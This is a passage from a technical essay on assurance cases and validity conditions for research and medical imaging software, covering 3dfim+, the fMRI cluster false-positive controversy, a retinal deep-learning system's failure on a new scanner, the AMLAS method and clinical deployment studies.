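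If the volunteer moves his head during the last reading and that reading comes out as 40, the correlation drops to 0.66. The calculation is correct, but a user can't tell from 0.66 alone that the input was bad. Other AFNI programs display the correlations as a map and attach a level of statistical confidence that depends on what the data are like.

Sayari Nejad derived the conditions from the mathematics because the program's documentation did not give any. The Pearson correlation has five conditions. Both signals should be on a continuous scale and linearly related. They should be bivariate normal, meaning roughly that a plot of one against the other forms an oval cloud, densest in the middle. There should be few or no outliers, and the scatter should be equally wide throughout. If the data fail these conditions, the user can switch to the Spearman correlation, which compares ranks and requires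 only that the signals move consistently in the same or opposite directions.

### The four sub-claims

The top claim is that 3dfim+ "delivers correct outputs" when people use it for its intended purpose, in its intended environment and within its operating assumptions. Smith and colleagues drew the case in GSN and split this claim into four subclaims.

| Sub-claim | Main evidence | What the researchers found |
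|---|---|---|
| The requirements are sound | A new requirements document, checked by an expert | The original documentation had gaps and ambiguities |
| The program implements them faithfully | Comparison with an independent calculation | The results matched |
| Somebody has identified all the relevant operating assumptions | Expert review of the new list | The original documentation listed no input assumptions |
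| The inputs satisfy those assumptions | Automatic checks and informed users | The program had no input check and gave no warning |

The reasoning is that if the requirements are right and the program follows them, the output can be wrong only because some assumption, known or unknown, does not hold. This is a good way to divide the problem, and very little of it is specific to brain imaging. The fourth sub-claim is an odd fit for the top claim, though, because a claim that the program works within its assumptions can be true even if every user breaks them. The 2017 version of the top claim did not mention operating assumptions, so it did require suitable inputs. Anyone who relies on a particular brain map also needs suitable inputs, under either version.

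The researchers worked mostly on the requirements. They followed an IEEE standard, under which a requirements document should be correct, unambiguous, complete, consistent, verifiable, modifiable and traceable. The standard also calls for requirements to be ranked by importance, but the researchers left this out because they considered all of theirs equally important. For several of the qualities, they reused one argument pattern, in which qualified reviewers comment on the document, the writers address the comments and the reviewers accept the result.

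### Testing without an answer key

A tester needs a source of correct answers, which software engineers call an oracle. Scientific programs often lack one because their inputs are continuous quantities and nobody knows the true output in advance. One substitute is a pseudo-oracle, a separate program that solves the same problem. If the two programs disagree, at least one is wrong or they are not answering the same question.

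For 3dfim+ this was fairly easy, because a correlation is a short calculation on a finite list of numbers. The researchers wrote their own version in Matlab, with one test for each functional requirement. On 180 frames of 64 × 64 × 28 voxels, both programs gave a highest correlation of 0.7802 and a lowest of −0.775843, but at different positions in the image. The highest value was at (50, 27, 21) in 3dfim+ and at (43, 28, 22) in Matlab, and the lowest value was shifted by the same amount.

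The researchers spent considerable time resolving the mismatch, which they traced to different coordinate conventions that the 3dfim+ manual did not explain. Neither program was faulty, but the mismatch could easily cause errors in use. If voxels are 3 mm wide, a shift of seven voxels would move a patch of brain activity by about 2 cm.

The comparison is good evidence that 3dfim+ calculates what the new requirements describe, but weaker evidence that the requirements are right, because the researchers took some of them from the program itself. The manual did not specify how 3dfim+ ranks tied values, so they read the source code, found that ties share the average of their positions (the values 3, 5, 5, 8 get ranks 1, 2.5, 2.5, 4), and wrote this into the requirements. A program will always pass a test against its own behaviour, but this did no harm here because averaging is the usual rule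 for the Spearman correlation.

Expert review was supposed to compensate for this weakness. The reviewer had an engineering degree and more than ten years' experience in medical imaging. Sayari Nejad's thesis contains 24 questions for reviewers and marks six of them as reviewed by this expert, including whether the input assumptions were reasonable and whether any were missing. Some of the questions were requests for help, such as one that asked the reviewer to explain the purpose of an optional input. Starting out ignorant of the field may have protected Smith and colleagues from confirmation bias, as they suggest, but it also made the completeness of their list depend heavily on one reviewer.

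The list omits the condition that successive readings be independent, which standard calculations of statistical confidence for a correlation also require. fMRI readings taken a couple of seconds apart are usually not independent. When they resemble each other, 180 readings contain less information than 180 independent ones, and a calculation that ignores this will overstate the confidence. AFNI's developers knew about the problem, and *FMRI Clustering in AFNI* (Cox, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes their recommended processing as allowing for correlation over time. Specialists could therefore have supplied this missing defeater for the third sub-claim.

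Even so, building the case was worthwhile. The researchers found no errors in the program's output, but they found the missing coordinate system, the undefined ranking rule and the unstated input assumptions. They say they probably would not have asked how users know whether their inputs are valid if they had not needed an answer for the argument. Sayari Nejad acknowledges open questions, including how to tell whether the evidence was sufficient and how to measure whether building the case had made the software more reliable.

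### What an unmet assumption can cost

Smith and colleagues chose fMRI partly because of a study that had alarmed the field. In *Cluster failure*, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016) used 3 million random analyses to test the tools for comparing groups of people in the three main fMRI packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI. They did not test 3dfim+.

Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015) describe the design in detail in *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, an earlier version of the study. They took resting-state brain scans of 396 healthy people, drew two groups at random and tested for a difference in brain activity during a task that nobody had performed. No real difference existed, so every significant result was a false positive. They repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of settings. With the usual correction for testing many voxels, about 5% of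 the analyses should have contained a false positive.

The packages met this standard when they tested each voxel separately, but often failed it with a more popular method that tests clusters. In that method, the software first keeps the voxels that pass a preliminary threshold, such as p = 0.01, and then checks whether any group of neighbouring voxels among them is larger than expected by chance. In the worst setting, 70% of analyses produced a false positive. A stricter preliminary threshold of p = 0.001 made false positives much less common, though the rate usually stayed above 5%.

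To decide how large a chance cluster can be, the software needs to know how similar the noise is in voxels some distance apart. The packages relied on a Gaussian curve, in which the correlation between two voxels at distance r is

f(r) = exp[−r² / (2b²)]

where b sets the width. In real scans the correlation falls off more slowly. Cox and colleagues, who maintain AFNI, found that a mixture fits better:

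h(r) = a exp[−r² / (2b²)] + (1 − a) exp[−r / c]

With invented values of b = 5 mm, c = 10 mm and a = 0.5, the Gaussian curve gives a correlation of 0.01 at a distance of 15 mm, and the mixture gives 0.12. Noise in distant voxels is therefore more correlated than the software assumes, which produces larger chance clusters that the software reports as brain activity. The packages also wrongly treated the noise as equally smooth throughout the brain.

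AFNI also had a coding error. For 15 years, the program that sets its cluster sizes mishandled the edges of simulated images. Cox, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *FMRI Clustering and False Positive Rates*, reran some of the analyses with and without the error and found that it added at most about 3 to 5 percentage points to the false-positive rate at p = 0.01, and 1 to 2 points at p = 0.001. At p = 0.01, correcting the curve made much more difference than fixing this error. Code review might have caught the error, but a program that implemented the Gaussian method perfectly would still have given far too many false positives.

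Cox and colleagues also objected to the headline figure of 70%. This was the highest false-positive rate in *Cluster failure*, and it did not come from AFNI. Most of the rates were between 20% and 40% at p = 0.01 and between 5% and 15% at p = 0.001. Cox and colleagues pointed out that the permutation test Eklund and colleagues favoured, which reshuffles the data to see what chance produces, also reached 40% in its worst setting. Their complaint about presentation is fair, but the main finding still holds, since even 20% is four times the intended rate.

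The original paper also said that its results cast doubt on the validity of some 40,000 fMRI studies, roughly the whole literature. In the NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), Nichols regretted the number and reported that the journal had agreed to print a correction, which refers to "a number of fMRI studies" and to weakly significant results. He estimated that about 3,500 papers had used the lenient threshold, and that another 13,000 had not corrected for multiple tests at all. In *Cluster failure revisited*, Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018) later put the number using the lenient threshold at about 2,500 of 23,000 studies. Not all of these are wrong, because a strong effect would survive a better analysis. Sayari Nejad's thesis mistakenly attributes the doubt about 3,500 studies to a bug in AFNI, when the cause was a broken assumption.

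Flandin and Friston (2017), in *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, reply that the method fails only with a low preliminary threshold, and that this is well known and consistent with the theory. In effect, they are describing a validity condition. But FSL's default setting was p = 0.01, so a user who kept it would violate the condition. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017), in a commentary on *Cluster failure*, point out that results also depend heavily on the resolution to which the software resamples the images, a further condition that the original study had not discussed.

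The problem persisted for some time after it was publicized. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* (2018) covered 270 studies that tested clusters, and 142 of them (53%) either used a threshold more lenient than p = 0.001 or did not report one. Some of those researchers will have planned their work before 2016, but studies that used FSL mostly kept its default of 0.01, which suggests that software defaults matter more than expert knowledge or published recommendations.

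### Tracing the aorta

The second McMaster case concerns a program that produces a picture instead of a statistic. *Using Assurance Cases to Guide Verification and Validation of Research Software* (Smith and Lin, 2024) examines AortaGeomRecon, which outlines the aorta, the body's main artery, in chest CT scans. The user draws a box around the region and marks one point in the ascending aorta and one in the descending aorta. The program then processes the scan slice by slice with a level-set method, which moves a contour across the image until it settles on the edge of the vessel. A programmer wrote the rules the program follows, and the user can adjust four settings.

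The top claim and the four sub-claims are almost the same as for 3dfim+. The evidence is stronger in one respect, because Smith and Lin call for a test on a synthetic 3D image of a pipe, stored in DICOM, the format hospitals use for scans. The tester decides where the pipe is, so the correct outline is known. But a pipe is much simpler than an aorta, which curves, branches and sits beside other structures of similar brightness.

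For real scans, the researchers used an older version of the software, written by a different developer, as a pseudo-oracle. It had outlined the aorta by thresholding, which selects pixels by their brightness. After every code change, an automatic test compares the new outline with this reference outline and requires a Dice coefficient of at least 95%. Because the two versions use different algorithms, they are less likely to make the same mistake.

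A program can meet a 95% Dice requirement despite a large local error. If the reference outline contains 10,000 voxels, the new program could omit 950 of them, all in one place, and still pass. Those might be the voxels that matter to a surgeon interested in a bulge in the vessel wall. The test also measures agreement with the older program rather than accuracy, so if the older program had missed the bulge, a new version that found it would score lower. Both limits also apply to learned models that outline structures.

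An expert's review again found problems that testing had not found. A code walkthrough showed that the algorithm depended too much on trial and error, and the developers replaced it with a more rigorous one that was also faster. Smith and Lin confined the case to correctness and left out the hazard analysis that a medical safety case would normally include.

The program deals with unsuitable inputs mainly through a warning. It opens with a message that "only qualified persons who have reviewed the user instructions" should use it, that the input should be a chest CT scan, and that the program is not responsible for detecting whether it has received one. The user has to click a button to continue and is then, according to Smith and Lin, responsible for providing valid input. They regard this explicit division of responsibility between software and user as one of the main strengths of an assurance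 case, and conclude that sometimes the only way to deal with a problem is to make it the user's responsibility.

### Does a warning answer the doubt?

Neither case records explicit defeaters. The following illustration, which is not part of the McMaster work, turns one of the input assumptions of 3dfim+ into a claim and challenges it:

- Claim: The reference signal and the voxel's signal are bivariate normal.
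- Defeater: The reference signal is a square wave, so it takes only two values.

The defeater is true of the finger-tapping experiment, which the researchers used to test the program. One of the two signals is always 0 or 1, so the two cannot be bivariate normal, and the claim is false for these data. As with any false side-claim, this casts doubt on the brain map's statistical confidence but does not show that the map is wrong.

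In this example the best response is to repair the condition, because it was stricter than necessary. When the experimenter fixes the reference signal in advance, the standard calculation requires only that the remaining noise be normal, have constant variance and be independent between readings. The defeater about successive readings applies to this new claim, but software can test for that problem in the data and adjust for it. Writing the assumption as a claim that could be false, and looking for a reason it might be, would have exposed a problem that the list of assumptions did not.

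Smith and colleagues proposed that 3dfim+ should remind users of their responsibilities, much as some films and video games warn about flashing lights. Such a message appears whether or not the input is suitable, so it scores 0 on Bloomfield and Rushby's measure of evidence for the claim that the inputs are valid. The version of 3dfim+ that AFNI released in July 2024 prints a warning, but it says only that the program is very old, may not be useful and will not be maintained.

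A warning can support the claim that the user has been told about the conditions. To show that the inputs are valid, the case also needs evidence that users can check the conditions and that they do so. It is doubtful that users of 3dfim+ can. The requirements document makes them responsible for ensuring that the data meet the assumptions, but expects them to know only first-year university linear algebra, which does not normally cover bivariate normality. Smith and colleagues compare the user to a car driver, who is responsible for driving safely, but drivers have to pass a test and can check their speed on a speedometer.

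The warning in AortaGeomRecon is easier to defend. A qualified person can see whether an image is a chest CT scan and check that the finished outline follows the aorta. Hafver and colleagues would accept an assumption that somebody else can reasonably control, and a qualified person can probably control this one. Even so, the developers could easily automate part of the check, since a DICOM file records the type of scan and the program could reject an MRI scan.

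Moving responsibility to the user is therefore legitimate when the user has the knowledge and means to take it on, and it is better than leaving the matter unstated. When the user lacks either, the defeater remains unanswered and the assurance case should record it as a residual doubt. A radiologist who reads mammograms with a learned model often lacks the necessary knowledge or means. The radiologist can see a misplaced outline on the screen, but cannot tell from a score of 0.7 alone whether it reflects a tumour or a new scanner that raises every score.

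## Assurance cases for learned imaging models

Some learned systems give a clinician more than a score to check. One system for reading eye scans first maps the tissues it finds, then suggests what to do about the patient. Researchers at the University of York used it to work out what an assurance case for a learned imaging model should contain. Its developers had also published unusually clear results on how changing the scanner affected it.

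### A retinal system in two parts

*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system built by the AI company DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The system takes an optical coherence tomography (OCT) scan, a three-dimensional image of the retina made with near-infrared light, and outputs one of four referral suggestions: urgent, semi-urgent, routine or observation only.

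Two neural networks run in sequence. The segmentation network converts the raw scan into a tissue map, giving each voxel one of 15 labels for a type of anatomy, disease or image fault. It was trained on 877 scans in which ophthalmologists had outlined the tissues by hand on about three of the 128 slices in each scan. The classification network receives only the map and suggests diagnoses and a referral. It was trained on 14,884 maps, each paired with a clinical label from a search of the patient's notes and a clinician's review of the scan.

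This design separates differences in how scanners show the same tissue from differences in how the same disease looks across patients. If the map of an eye is the same whichever scanner took the picture, the classification network can stay as it is when a clinic buys a new machine. On the original scanner, the system was no more accurate than a single network trained to go straight from scan to referral. Both had an error rate of 5.5%.

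That rate comes from a test on 997 patients whose scans were not used in training. Graders determined the correct referral from each patient's full records, including what happened after the first visit, and the system got 55 wrong. Eight Moorfields experts, four retina specialists and four optometrists, judged the same patients. Using the scan alone, the best two specialists were wrong for 6.7% and 6.8% of the patients, and the other six experts did significantly worse than the system. When the experts also had a photograph of the retina and the patient's notes, five of the eight performed about as well as the system.

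### The argument behind the results

De Fauw and colleagues wrote a performance study, which leaves the reader to work out what the results justify. Picardi and Habli (2019) reconstructed the study's implied argument in *Perspectives on Assurance Case Development for Retinal Disease Diagnosis using Deep Learning* and drew it in GSN, with one fragment for each network.

In the fragment for the segmentation network, the claim is that the network creates detailed maps a person can interpret. For clear scans, the evidence is that these maps agree with hand-drawn ones. For ambiguous scans, the developers rely on several trained copies of the network, which can produce different but plausible maps, as several experts might. In the fragment for the classification network, the claim is that the network equals or exceeds expert performance when it receives such maps. This fragment's context notes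 list the training and test sets, the source of the correct answers and the experts' years of experience.

Picardi and Habli's analysis leaves at least six questions open:

- Do the results hold outside Moorfields? All the data came from there, and the case offers "no evidence for generalisation".
- Are the data of good quality, and are they relevant to the clinic that will use the system?
- Are the eight experts representative of the clinicians with whom people will compare the system?
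- Do clinicians accept the displayed maps and benefit from them? The diagram marks this claim as undeveloped.
- Why does a particular map lead to a particular referral? A clinician can inspect the map but not the step that follows it.
- Is matching the experts good enough for patient safety, once human and organisational factors come into play?

More testing of the same kind could answer the questions about hospitals, data and experts. The question about safety is harder, because it is whether accurate referral is the right claim to make. A system could match the specialists on average and still make its mistakes on the patients who lose their sight fastest. De Fauw and colleagues found that their system never recommended observation alone for a patient who needed an urgent referral. They also scored every wrong diagnosis by its likely consequences, and the system's average score was better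 than any expert's. Both results would be worth including in a safety case, but neither appears in the York diagram.

### Assurance claim points

Picardi and Habli found the same structure in both fragments and proposed it as a preliminary pattern. In this pattern, performance evidence supports a claim about how a model performs in a stated setting, with the training, validation and test data and the benchmark as context. A developer fills in each part for a new model. Reviewers then examine the links between the parts, rather than only checking that a performance figure has met its target.

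In GSN, an assurance claim point is a small mark on the line between two elements. It refers the reader to a separate argument for having confidence in that connection. In the retinal case, the main argument would include the result that the system was wrong for 55 of 997 patients, and the separate argument would explain why those patients are a fair test for the clinic in question. Keeping the arguments separate lets readers see when there is only weak reason to think a strong result applies to that clinic.

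The table sets out what such arguments would have to establish for the retinal system, and what the 2018 study offers towards them.

| Link | What the separate argument must establish | What the study offers |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | The clinic resembles those in the test | 32 sites and 37 scanners, all belonging to Moorfields |
| Training data | The labels are reliable | Notes search, with clinicians reviewing the scans |
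| Test data | The test scans resemble those the clinic will send | Routine scans, after several exclusions |
| Benchmark | The correct answers are correct, and the experts are a fair comparison | Later records for the answers; eight experts, all from Moorfields |

The exclusions matter most for a documented regime. De Fauw and colleagues left out conditions with fewer than ten cases, and scans too poor to show the layers of the retina, which a clinic would normally retake. For patients labelled urgent or semi-urgent, they used only scans from before treatment began, because treatment changes the eye and makes the recorded label wrong. Each of these choices is reasonable, and each is also a validity condition. The evidence does not cover a clinic that uses the system to follow patients through treatment, or one that does not retake bad scans. These conditions are in the study's methods section,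 where a clinician is unlikely to look. As with 3dfim+, writing the argument brings together conditions that the documentation had scattered or left out.

The benchmark for referrals is stronger than in many imaging studies because the correct answers do not depend on what the experts thought at the time. The eight experts all agreed on only 63.5% of cases even with all the information available, so a majority vote would have been an unreliable standard. The study did use a majority vote to decide which diseases were present in each scan, so anyone relying on the system's list of diseases needs a different confidence argument from someone relying on its referrals.

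### A failure on a new scanner and its repair

De Fauw and colleagues ran their main test on scans from a Topcon machine. They then tried scans from a Spectralis machine, made by another company, without changing either network, and the system was wrong for 54 of 116 patients.

Structures look different in Spectralis images, and the tissue maps showed that the segmentation network had labelled them as additional layers of the retina. The outputs of the five copies of the network also differed strongly from one another, a warning sign that software could in principle detect.

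Clinicians outlined tissues in 152 Spectralis scans, and the researchers retrained the segmentation network on these together with the original Topcon scans. They did not retrain the classification network. On the same 116 patients, the number of wrong referrals fell from 54 to 4. The researchers also ran a small feasibility study on a third machine, a Cirrus, whose images differ less from Topcon images than Spectralis images do.

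| Scanner | Size of test | Error before retraining | Outlined scans added | Error after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topcon | 997 patients | 5.5% | None | Not applicable |
| Spectralis | 116 patients | 46.6% | 152 | 3.4% |
| Cirrus | 61 scans | 16.4% | 6 | 9.8% |

Here the defeater changed from undercutting to rebutting. Before anyone tried the Spectralis scans, it only undercut the claim that the system worked on that scanner, because the Topcon test gave no information about them. The 46.6% error rate then rebutted the claim. Retraining repaired the system so that the defeater no longer applied, but did not refute it, since the doubt was correct. Because the fault lay in one stage of the pipeline, the repair required no new scans with confirmed referral decisions for training, although building the classification network had required 14,884 of them.

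The repaired claim is weaker than the 3.4% figure suggests, because with four errors among 116 patients, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. Five retina specialists, working with the photographs and notes, each made two to four errors on the same patients. The system's result is compatible with expert performance, but the test was too small to establish that the two are equal. The 5.5% figure for Topcon scans comes from the network trained on Topcon scans alone. A hospital that runs the retrained network on both machines is using a new version, and a strict reviewer would ask for the large test to be repeated.

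The results also cast doubt on De Fauw and colleagues' description of the tissue maps as "device-independent". The maps were independent of the scanner only after the network had learned from each scanner, and six outlined scans were not enough to bring the Cirrus error down to the level of the others. Picardi and Habli's diagram repeats the claim of device independence and supports it with the AUC for urgent referrals, which was 99.21% on Topcon scans and 99.93% on Spectralis scans. The Spectralis figure comes from after the retraining, and the diagram does not include the 46.6%. Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, the repaired defeater would stay in the case as a comment, so a hospital with a fourth make of scanner would see how badly the system might fail on it.

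### The retinal argument with defeaters

Neither the 2018 study nor the York analysis records defeaters. The following illustration, which belongs to neither, adds three of them to the argument:

- Claim: For patients newly referred with problems in the central retina, the system's referral suggestions are at least as accurate as a retina specialist's.
- Scanner defeater: The clinic uses a make of scanner that the segmentation network has not learned.
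- Hospital defeater: The clinic's patients or referral rules differ from those at Moorfields.
- Benchmark defeater: Specialists in the clinic know more about each patient than the specialists in the test did.

Their status depends on who is asking.

| Defeater | A Moorfields clinic with a Topcon scanner | Another hospital with a Topcon scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner | Refuted by the equipment inventory | Refuted by the equipment inventory |
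| Hospital | Refuted, if patients still resemble those of 2012 to 2017 | Open until the hospital runs its own test |
| Benchmark | Partly answered by the experts' second session | Open, because its specialists took no part |

The scanner defeater is the easiest to manage. An input check can reject scans from an unfamiliar machine, and the Spectralis result gives developers a rough idea of what adding a scanner would require.

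Retraining the segmentation network would not resolve the hospital defeater. Even if the maps were perfect, the referrals could still be wrong, because De Fauw and colleagues chose the rules that turn a diagnosis into a referral to suit Moorfields. A hospital with different rules could change that step fairly easily, but it would have more trouble with diseases that are common among its patients and were too rare at Moorfields to enter the study. The 32 sites cover a wide range of Londoners, which is some reason for optimism, but they share an employer, a records system and a way of grading scans. The hospital must either collect confirmed outcomes for a sample of its own patients or accept that the claim does not cover it.

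Results from the session where the experts had photographs and notes partly address the benchmark defeater. The system did better than three of the eight experts and about as well as the other five, a weaker result than against experts who had only the scan. A case should use the harder comparison because it is closer to how specialists work. The case's writers could also remove the defeater by changing the claim to an absolute one, such as "the system is wrong for no more than 8% of patients". This claim needs no comparison with experts, but somebody then has to decide whether 8% is acceptable.

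### AMLAS and the operating environment

The York researchers later developed a general method, the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) published the first version as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) published a journal version, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. Despite its name, the method suits any model that learns from labelled examples, including one that only advises a clinician. Each of its six stages produces documents and a GSN pattern that the developer fills in. The right-hand column of the table gives invented equivalents for the mammography model.

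| Stage | How the operating environment enters | Mammography example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | A written description becomes context for the top claim | Screening clinics with scanner A |
| 2. Requirements | Experts list the features that may vary, and by how much | Breast density, radiation dose |
| 3. Data | Developers check that the data cover those features | Images at every density and dose |
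| 4. Learning | Developers record their design choices and test candidate models | A log of why they chose version 2.1 |
| 5. Verification | Independent testers use new and deliberately difficult data | Very dense breasts at the lowest dose |
| 6. Deployment | A log records assumptions, and monitors look for violations | A check of the scanner's name |

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with a car that must recognise stop signs. In the scoping stage, safety analysis leads to a requirement that the car's software detect a stop sign in 95% of video frames when the sign is within 80 metres. In the requirements stage, this becomes a target for the network of at least 0.90 mean average precision, a measure that combines finding the signs, avoiding false alarms and locating each sign correctly in the image. The network must meet the target across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, lighting,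 obstruction and damage to the sign.

In the data stage, the developers check that the data are relevant to the place of use, cover all the listed features, have accurate labels, and are balanced between types of sign. In the example, the available pictures came from Germany, so the developers had to remove signs that do not exist in Britain. Too few pictures showed heavy rain, so they added synthetic ones. For completeness, they wanted samples of every viable combination of features. Their six features, with three or four levels each, allow up to 1,728 combinations. A similar list for mammography would quickly produce combinations that no hospital has seen in a woman with cancer.

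The verification stage is the most interesting one for validity conditions because testers can use it to find where a condition stops holding. In the stop-sign example, they add more and more artificial fog to the pictures until precision drops below 0.90, at a fog level of 0.5 on their scale. If fog on the road never gets that thick, they can argue that the network is robust to it. Otherwise, they have a measured limit beyond which nobody should rely on the network. A developer of imaging models could do the same with noise or radiation dose and state the result as a condition that software can check.

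The method is limited because testers can vary only features that somebody listed in the requirements stage and that they know how to simulate. The hip-fracture model, which had learned from information such as the priority of the x-ray order, would have passed any number of tests with added noise.

AMLAS is also weaker at recording the environment than at testing it. The scoping stage records the description as a GSN context, so nothing in the argument becomes false when a clinic changes its scanner. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that a complete description is particularly hard to write for complex, open settings. They suggest that developers may need a separate argument for confidence in each context document, but they omit these arguments from the pattern for clarity. Their diagrams do use assurance claim points for the data and model training. The patterns therefore include the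 argument for the data, one of the three things left most uncertain in the retinal case, but the developer has to supply the argument for the setting. The third, the benchmark, is mostly covered in the requirements stage, where the developer has to justify the performance target.

The deployment stage partly makes up for this. It includes a claim that a process running throughout the system's life will deal acceptably with any violation of the deployment assumptions. Unlike a context, this claim can fail, and a reviewer could attach the scanner defeater to it. The log of assumptions is supposed to cover the hardware, the sensors and the kinds of input the model is likely to receive. The mammography hospital would naturally record "every image comes from scanner A" there.

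### How two manufacturers argued for safety

Developers who follow AMLAS have a great deal to document, so it matters whether companies work in a similar way. NHS Digital, then the technology arm of the health service in England, examined this with two manufacturers. Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022) report the results in *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*. One company's model acts as a second reader of mammograms, and the other's predicts which patients are at risk of needing unplanned hospital care. The reviewers held three one-hour workshops with each company.

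Both companies inferred safety from performance metrics. The breast-screening company said it was "difficult to separate improved performance with improved safety", because a more accurate decision is a safer one. It added that the safety of the wider service also depends on how a hospital deploys the model and organises the work around it. The other company required an AUC above 0.80 and no missed cases associated with extreme events such as death. AMLAS calls for deriving the model's targets from the ways in which the whole service could harm a patient, but neither company did so.

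Laher and colleagues object that a metric can be too general to protect particular groups of patients or people with rare conditions. A metric can also miss the problem entirely, as a minimum AUC would have missed the extra recalls on the new scanner in the mammography example. The breast-screening company would probably have caught this problem at installation, because it runs its model at each new site before use and checks recall and cancer detection rates as well as sensitivity and specificity. It then recalibrates the model if necessary. This is a sensible answer to the hospital defeater and better than the company's stated reasoning about safety, but it would not help a site that replaced its scanner a year later unless somebody knew to repeat the checks.

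The reviewers also asked where data drift belongs among the four properties of data in AMLAS, but the discussions ended without a consensus. Drift may be hard to place because it is a change in how a dataset relates to the images that now arrive, rather than in the dataset itself. A set of mammograms from scanner A remains as accurate, balanced and complete as when the developer collected it, even if new images differ from it. Relevance is the closest of the four properties because it compares the data with the place of use, but developers assess it before deployment and have no reason to return to it afterwards. Drift fits better in the deployment log, where Paterson and colleagues' 2025 version calls for developers to record the inputs they expect. That version also calls for a way to detect when the model is working outside its safe scope. But the same article lists monitoring among the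 open questions, so developers still lack an agreed way to check whether the inputs match what they recorded.

Laher and colleagues found two other gaps. AMLAS had no stage after deployment, although healthcare models need continuing monitoring and modification. It also gave most of the responsibility for deployment to the manufacturer, even though the hospital controls the scanners, the staff and the flow of patients. The 2025 version still has six stages, but it describes two kinds of monitoring within the last one. Online monitoring compares the model's performance in use with its requirements. Offline monitoring looks for changes in the clinic or organisation that make those requirements out of date.

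The review covered only two companies, and its writers included employees of two health-technology firms and Habli, one of the creators of AMLAS. Its conclusion that AMLAS suits healthcare deserves some caution for both reasons. The gaps it reports are more convincing, since the writers had little reason to invent them. The review recommended supplementary guidance for healthcare, which the English NHS published in 2023 for manufacturers who already have to write a safety case under NHS clinical safety standards.

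### From the model to the clinic

A model-level case leaves out much of what happens to a patient. De Fauw and colleagues compared their system with experts but did not test experts using it. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* argues that AMLAS and the York pattern for diagnosis help to make the model itself trustworthy but do not fully address how clinicians and models interact. Paterson and colleagues largely agree. They consider safety a property of the whole system and say that developers have to combine AMLAS with other guidance to cover the rest of it.

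Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) try to show how the parts fit together in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*. AMLAS supplies the argument about a model trained for one purpose. The argument above it covers the system the model works in, including backup arrangements, monitoring and human oversight, and the one above that weighs safety against other values such as privacy and fairness. A further part deals with general-purpose models, whose developers do not know where people will use them. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends AMLAS to models that learn by trial and error.

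For an imaging model, the scanner, the reconstruction software and the radiologist belong in the system argument. The validity conditions for one mammography model would therefore be spread over two arguments, which might be maintained by people in different organisations. To check whether a scanner it has just bought was included in the test, a hospital would need information from the manufacturer.

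*A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) covers a system that already had regulatory approval and that pathologists use to examine images of biopsy tissue. The team behind the case included engineers from York and clinicians from Oxford. According to Paterson and colleagues, clinical use revealed hazards that the design stages had missed, and the team had to go back to its original hazard analysis. In one of these hazards, the system correctly reports that a sample contains cancer but marks too little of the affected tissue on its map.

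This hazard is a good argument against inferring safety from metrics. In a test that scores each sample as cancer or not cancer, the result would count as a success, but a pathologist who trusted the map might underestimate the extent of the disease. The problem becomes apparent only when someone considers how the pathologist uses the output. Unlike the failures that validity conditions are meant to prevent, it can occur on an ordinary image from an approved scanner. The assurance case would therefore need this defeater even if the documented regime were complete and every condition satisfied.

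In *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026), the University of Oxford announced the results of Articulate Pro, a study led by Verrill and one of the first to follow such a system in live NHS use. At three specialist centres, pathologists reported 1,049 of 1,613 cases with the system's help. In one part of the study, they first made a diagnosis without the system. After seeing its output, they changed the diagnosis or cancer grade for 21 of 386 patients (5.4%), and five of those changes could have affected treatment. The retinal study lacked this kind of evidence about clinicians and the system working together. Picardi and Habli's question about Moorfields applies here too, since a general hospital with fewer specialist pathologists might use the same output quite differently.

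## What a stated set of validity conditions implies about error

The documented regime for the mammography model, R, might consist of version 2.1, scanner A, standard views and women attending routine screening. The hospital can check whether an examination falls inside R, but it also needs to know how often the model will be wrong on such examinations. It has to make a further assumption to derive a bound on that error rate from R and the test results.

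### From tested cases to later cases

The test supports a bound on the error rate for examinations like those the manufacturer sampled. The hospital may apply the same bound to its own examinations if

P(error | R, in later use) ≤ P(error | R, in the test)

where P(error | R) is the probability that the model is wrong on an examination inside R. The usual reason to expect this is that the later cases resemble the tested cases in everything that affects error. Meeting the listed conditions does not guarantee that.

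R leaves out breast positioning, for example. Suppose technicians positioned the breast well for 90% of the women with cancer in the test, and the model missed 15% of those cancers. They positioned it badly for the other 10%, and the model missed 65% of those. The overall miss rate is

0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.20

which matches the 20 misses among 100 cancers in the developer's test. If the hospital's technicians position the breast badly for 40% of the women with cancer, the miss rate there is

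0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.35

Every examination is inside R, and the model and scanner are the same as before, but the model misses 35% of cancers, more than the 25% the target allows.

In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) account for this kind of weighting by estimating the probability that a classifier is wrong on a random input from its operational profile, the distribution of inputs it receives in use. A bound can fail because the profile changes, as with positioning, or because the error rate for one kind of input changes, as it might after a software update.

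The hospital's patients need not match the tested women in every respect, only in those that affect the learned model's errors. But nobody has a full list of those respects, so an assurance case should state the assumption that the two groups match on them as a side-claim that reviewers can challenge.

### How many cancers a test needs

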